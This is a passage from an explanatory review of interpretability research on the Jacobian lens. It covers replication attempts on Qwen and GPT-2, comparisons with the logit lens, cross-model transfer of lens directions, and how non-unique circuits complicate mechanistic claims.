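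Swapping the country could change the answer even if the model never takes two steps. The direction for *Paris* may be roughly the direction for *France* plus a general direction for capital cities. The model could then work out "something French" and "a capital city" in parallel and add them. Replacing the *France* direction would also remove much of the *Paris* direction, so the swap would affect the answer directly.

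Gurnee and colleagues have evidence against this explanation for Claude. In the middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept was much more effective than swapping the answer, which is hard to explain if both swaps change the same thing. The result for Qwen was the opposite. Nanda thinks the questions were too easy and included too many pairs like *France* and *Paris*. He may be right, but for now the Qwen result doesn't show two-step reasoning. Questions like the one about the spider's legs would be a better test, since there is no obvious reason for *spider* and *eight* to have related directions.

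#### Poetry and arithmetic

In the poetry experiment on Claude, changing the planned rhyme also changed the words leading up to it, so that a line ended with "the morning light" instead of "the coming fight". In the arithmetic experiment, the intermediate results appeared in successive bands of layers. Neither result replicated on Qwen. Nanda suggests that his team may have made a mistake or that Qwen may be less capable than Claude. He adds that the team had to build new datasets and hadn't refined them much.

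If the team made a mistake, the claim about Claude might still extend to Qwen. If Qwen can't do the sums without writing out the steps, there was no silent calculation to find, so the failure doesn't count against the claim. Measuring Qwen's accuracy on the same prompts would help distinguish between these explanations.

The lens itself could also be the reason the pattern doesn't appear in another model. Nanda points out that many models split numbers into single digits, so a J-lens map of such a model can't have a row for 21. Gurnee and colleagues also located the arithmetic steps in Claude without the lens, by comparing average activations, and found the same bands of layers. If repeating that comparison on Qwen revealed steps that didn't appear with the lens, the lens would be the problem.

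The lens may also suit some tasks better than others. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that it favours "coherent" features, which are directions along which small changes grow strongly and consistently as they pass through the network. When they altered a task to make its features more or less coherent, the lens's response changed as their theory predicted. A model could therefore use a feature that the lens hardly detects. It is unclear whether this explains the failures on Qwen.

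Nanda's team also made a lens for a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, using only four texts. The lens seemed to do reasonably well, but they didn't check it closely.

### The J-lens on GPT-2

A LessWrong post reports a less favourable result. Its author, who describes themself as a beginner and not an AI researcher, compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). They rewrote the method to run on an ordinary computer and checked the code in two ways. Replacing the lens matrix with one that changes nothing gave exactly the logit lens, as it should, and the calculated derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the network.

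The main test used 60 new prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top next-token prediction at each layer, with 1 as the best rank. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small. Its median rank was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens stayed between 1 and 43 throughout. On GPT-2 medium, the post reports that the J-lens did better at one of 23 layers, but the ranks it gives for that layer are 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens, which is at best a tie.

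A second test covered the next five tokens, where the J-lens should have an advantage because it includes effects on later positions. It did worse at all five distances. The gap on GPT-2 small was 8 to 9 nats, which means the J-lens gave the right token a probability thousands of times lower. The post says the gap widened in the larger model, but its figures for GPT-2 medium are smaller, at 5 to 7 nats. The difference between the nearest token and the ones further ahead did grow.

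The author then tried to make the result go away:

- **More data.** The first lens used 30 sequences and the second used 150. The J-lens still lost at every layer of GPT-2 small.
- **Token frequency.** Both lenses add the same fixed set of numbers near the end of the calculation, and these numbers correlated with how common each token is (0.656). Common tokens therefore start with an advantage. Removing it made both lenses much worse, but the J-lens still lost at all 11 layers.
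- **Simplifying the matrix.** Keeping only the largest 1% of its entries gave the J-lens a win at 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts it produced only nine different top tokens, all of them fillers such as commas and spaces.
- **Skipping the start of each text.** Leaving out the first 32 positions improved the average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, which was still far behind the logit lens.

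The third check is useful for anyone who makes keyword maps. A lens that always predicts commas can score well on ranks because commas are often the right answer, and reading the top tokens exposed this problem immediately.

### How far the GPT-2 result reaches

The main test measures next-token prediction, a known weakness of the J-lens, so the result doesn't show whether *spider* would appear in a map of the riddle.

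The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. Aryaman Arora, an interpretability researcher, notes that it works there because GPT-2's residual stream is more stable across layers than that of GPT-Neo, a similar model. The J-lens corrects for changes between layers, so it has less to correct in GPT-2.

A mistake in the code is possible but seems less likely, because *Anthropic's J-Lens*, another LessWrong post, also found that the standard J-lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2 medium. The post attributes this to a few strong directions in the lens matrix that favour grammar and punctuation. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix, $J+\lambda I$, improved the results at every layer. At layer 12, the adjusted lens scored 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens.

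Most of that improvement is unsurprising because, as $\lambda$ grows, the original matrix matters less and the readout approaches the logit lens, which was already better. Only the part above 0.275 suggests that the J-lens adds something, and, as noted in the post, some of the samples had only 32 items.

Two people can still make the same choices and get the same poor result. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a page on Hugging Face, lists several details that are easy to get wrong, such as which layer to use as the target and how to average over texts of different lengths. Reading a layer's input instead of its output gives a matrix so similar to the right one (a cosine of 0.96) that the error looks like noise. The derivative check in the GPT-2 test wouldn't catch these errors. The twentyfold improvement from skipping early positions also shows how much one setting can matter.

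Model size is another possible explanation. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, made J-lenses for 23 language models with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. In each model, they measured the angle between the lens directions for every pair among 1,456 words, then compared the results between models from different families. The average score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same arrangement, was 0.50 in the first layer and 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.64 for the models' output tables alone. Agreement increased with size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

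Both GPT-2 models are smaller than that, which fits the objection. But the study didn't include GPT-2, and agreement with other models isn't the same as accuracy. A direct test would run the GPT-2 comparison on several sizes of one model family, using intermediate concepts as well as next tokens.

Murphy and Brostow also provide some of the best evidence that lens directions carry over between models. They used 6,000 words to find a rotation from one model's directions to another's, then applied it to 300 other words. Adding the rotated directions to the second model's activations pushed it towards those words 92% as effectively as the best general linear map. So *spider* probably has a similar position relative to other words in many models. New maps and swaps in each model are needed to show whether *spider* appears at the same point in a riddle and whether the model uses it to find the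 number of legs.

### The same answers from different circuits

Two models may answer the same new questions correctly but work in different ways, and a single model may work differently on two sets of prompts even if it answers both correctly. The study by Geng and colleagues is relevant here, though less directly than its title suggests. They used several automatic methods to find circuits of a fixed size in GPT-2 small, a small attention-only model and ten artificial models with known mechanisms. They then measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 unseen prompts.

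On seven of the ten artificial models, EAP-IG found 25 to 30 different circuits that matched the full model on 100% of answers on average. In GPT-2 small, 30 different circuits for the task about years produced a valid year 99.7% of the time on average. Correct behaviour on new prompts therefore wasn't enough to identify which connections mattered.

This doesn't show that the mechanisms were different. Two circuits can differ in their connections and still carry out the same process, as Makou and colleagues found for copying. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's outputs without capturing the real mechanism, and they limit their conclusion to how researchers rank circuits.

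That conclusion is relevant to causal maps too. The usual way to score a circuit is to replace everything outside it with activations from other prompts and see how closely the output probabilities match the full model's. In 13% to 24% of comparisons on the four tasks in ordinary language models, depending on the search method, the better-scoring circuit matched the model's behaviour less well on unseen prompts. The replacements change the circuit's inputs, so a circuit can score well because it is robust to those changes. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 cases selected because the wrong ranking persisted on new prompts.

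Correct answers and a similar map are not enough to show that a second model uses the same mechanism. If both models use *spider* to find the number of legs, swapping it for *ant* should change both answers from 8 to 6. Authors can then swap in animals that the models get wrong. If a model answers that scorpions have ten legs, swapping in *scorpion* should produce 10 rather than the correct answer of 8.
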